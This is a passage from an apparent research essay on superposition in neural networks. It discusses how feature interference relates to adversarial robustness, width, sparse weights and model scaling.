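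That agreement doesn't establish the cause. Shi and colleagues caution that matching exponents can't identify a mechanism without interventions, and Liu and colleagues cite other theories in which loss falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues' results from small models are stronger evidence, because there they changed the amount of superposition directly.

Attacking these small models would also be a fairer test than the earlier attacks on autoencoders, because it would compare different amounts of superposition on the same data.

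Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, whereas someone worried about interference would recommend discouraging it. Weight decay can have either effect. In Liu and colleagues' autoencoder, it reduced superposition because the model could drop rare features. In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, strong weight decay crowded the classes together because the network could use fewer dimensions but still had to represent every class.

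### Does robustness have to cost capability?

Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes how superposition could explain this, with networks giving up capacity in order to make their features more orthogonal. The geometry supports this when the width is fixed, because a network must then either drop some features to reduce interference among the others, or reduce interference for a few features at the expense of the rest.

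Adding width removes that constraint. In the artificial classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, no attack succeeded once there were as many dimensions as classes, and accuracy stayed high. The splitting experiments show that a network can gain width and accuracy without more weights, and some networks with spare capacity gained features during adversarial training. Interference therefore suggests that robustness requires either more width or some loss of capability.

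Making a model wide enough to avoid interference could require far more weights. For example, giving each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary its own dimension would take a layer about 31 times as wide as the current 4,096 dimensions. Widening only the last layer wouldn't help if a linear map produced it from the same 4,096 numbers, because the token directions would still be confined to 4,096 dimensions. Widening the whole network by that factor at the same depth would give most of its weight matrices nearly 1,000 times as many weights.

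Sparse weights could in principle allow a layer to have many more neurons without adding weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, enough to give each of 128,000 neurons about 131 connections. Nobody knows whether a language model built this way would learn as well as a dense one. Kong and colleagues tested much milder splits. With eight neurons, their gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses, so extra neurons can't indefinitely make up for a shortage of weights.

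Sparse networks also need suitable hardware and more memory for activations. But splitting worked almost as well when two of every four weights were zero, a pattern that existing chips support. On CIFAR-100 with eight original neurons, this pattern gave 61.7% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for an unrestricted random split and 53.9% without splitting.

Greater width wouldn't help if robustness lowers accuracy for a reason other than lost capacity. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a robust network has to give up patterns that are useful but brittle, and extra capacity wouldn't make those patterns safe to use. Researchers could test the two explanations by adversarially training networks of increasing width with the same number of non-zero weights. If lost capacity is the problem, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks should shrink as features overlap less, whereas much of the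 gap should remain if the problem is brittle patterns.

### Whether scale alone is enough

Larger models are usually wider, and the overlap between any two features tends to shrink with width. However, Liu and colleagues estimate from the Chinchilla family of models that the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the width. Halving the average squared overlap requires doubling the width, which takes about 5.7 times as many parameters.

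Resistance to attack improves more slowly still, because the magnification is √(n/m) rather than 1/m. For a fixed number of features, halving the magnification takes four times the width and about 33 times the parameters. This fixed-feature case applies to the output layer, where the vocabulary sets the number of tokens. In the middle layers, a larger model may also learn more features. If n grows in proportion to m, the overlap between each pair still shrinks and predictions still improve, but an attacker's advantage from overlap doesn't change.

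Increasing a model's size should reduce hallucinations caused by a full memory more than those caused by false associations learned from the data, which could persist in a model of any size.

Liu and colleagues observe that developers seem to have scaled models from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers. This doesn't change the width m, so overlap in the largest models may have fallen much less than their parameter counts suggest.
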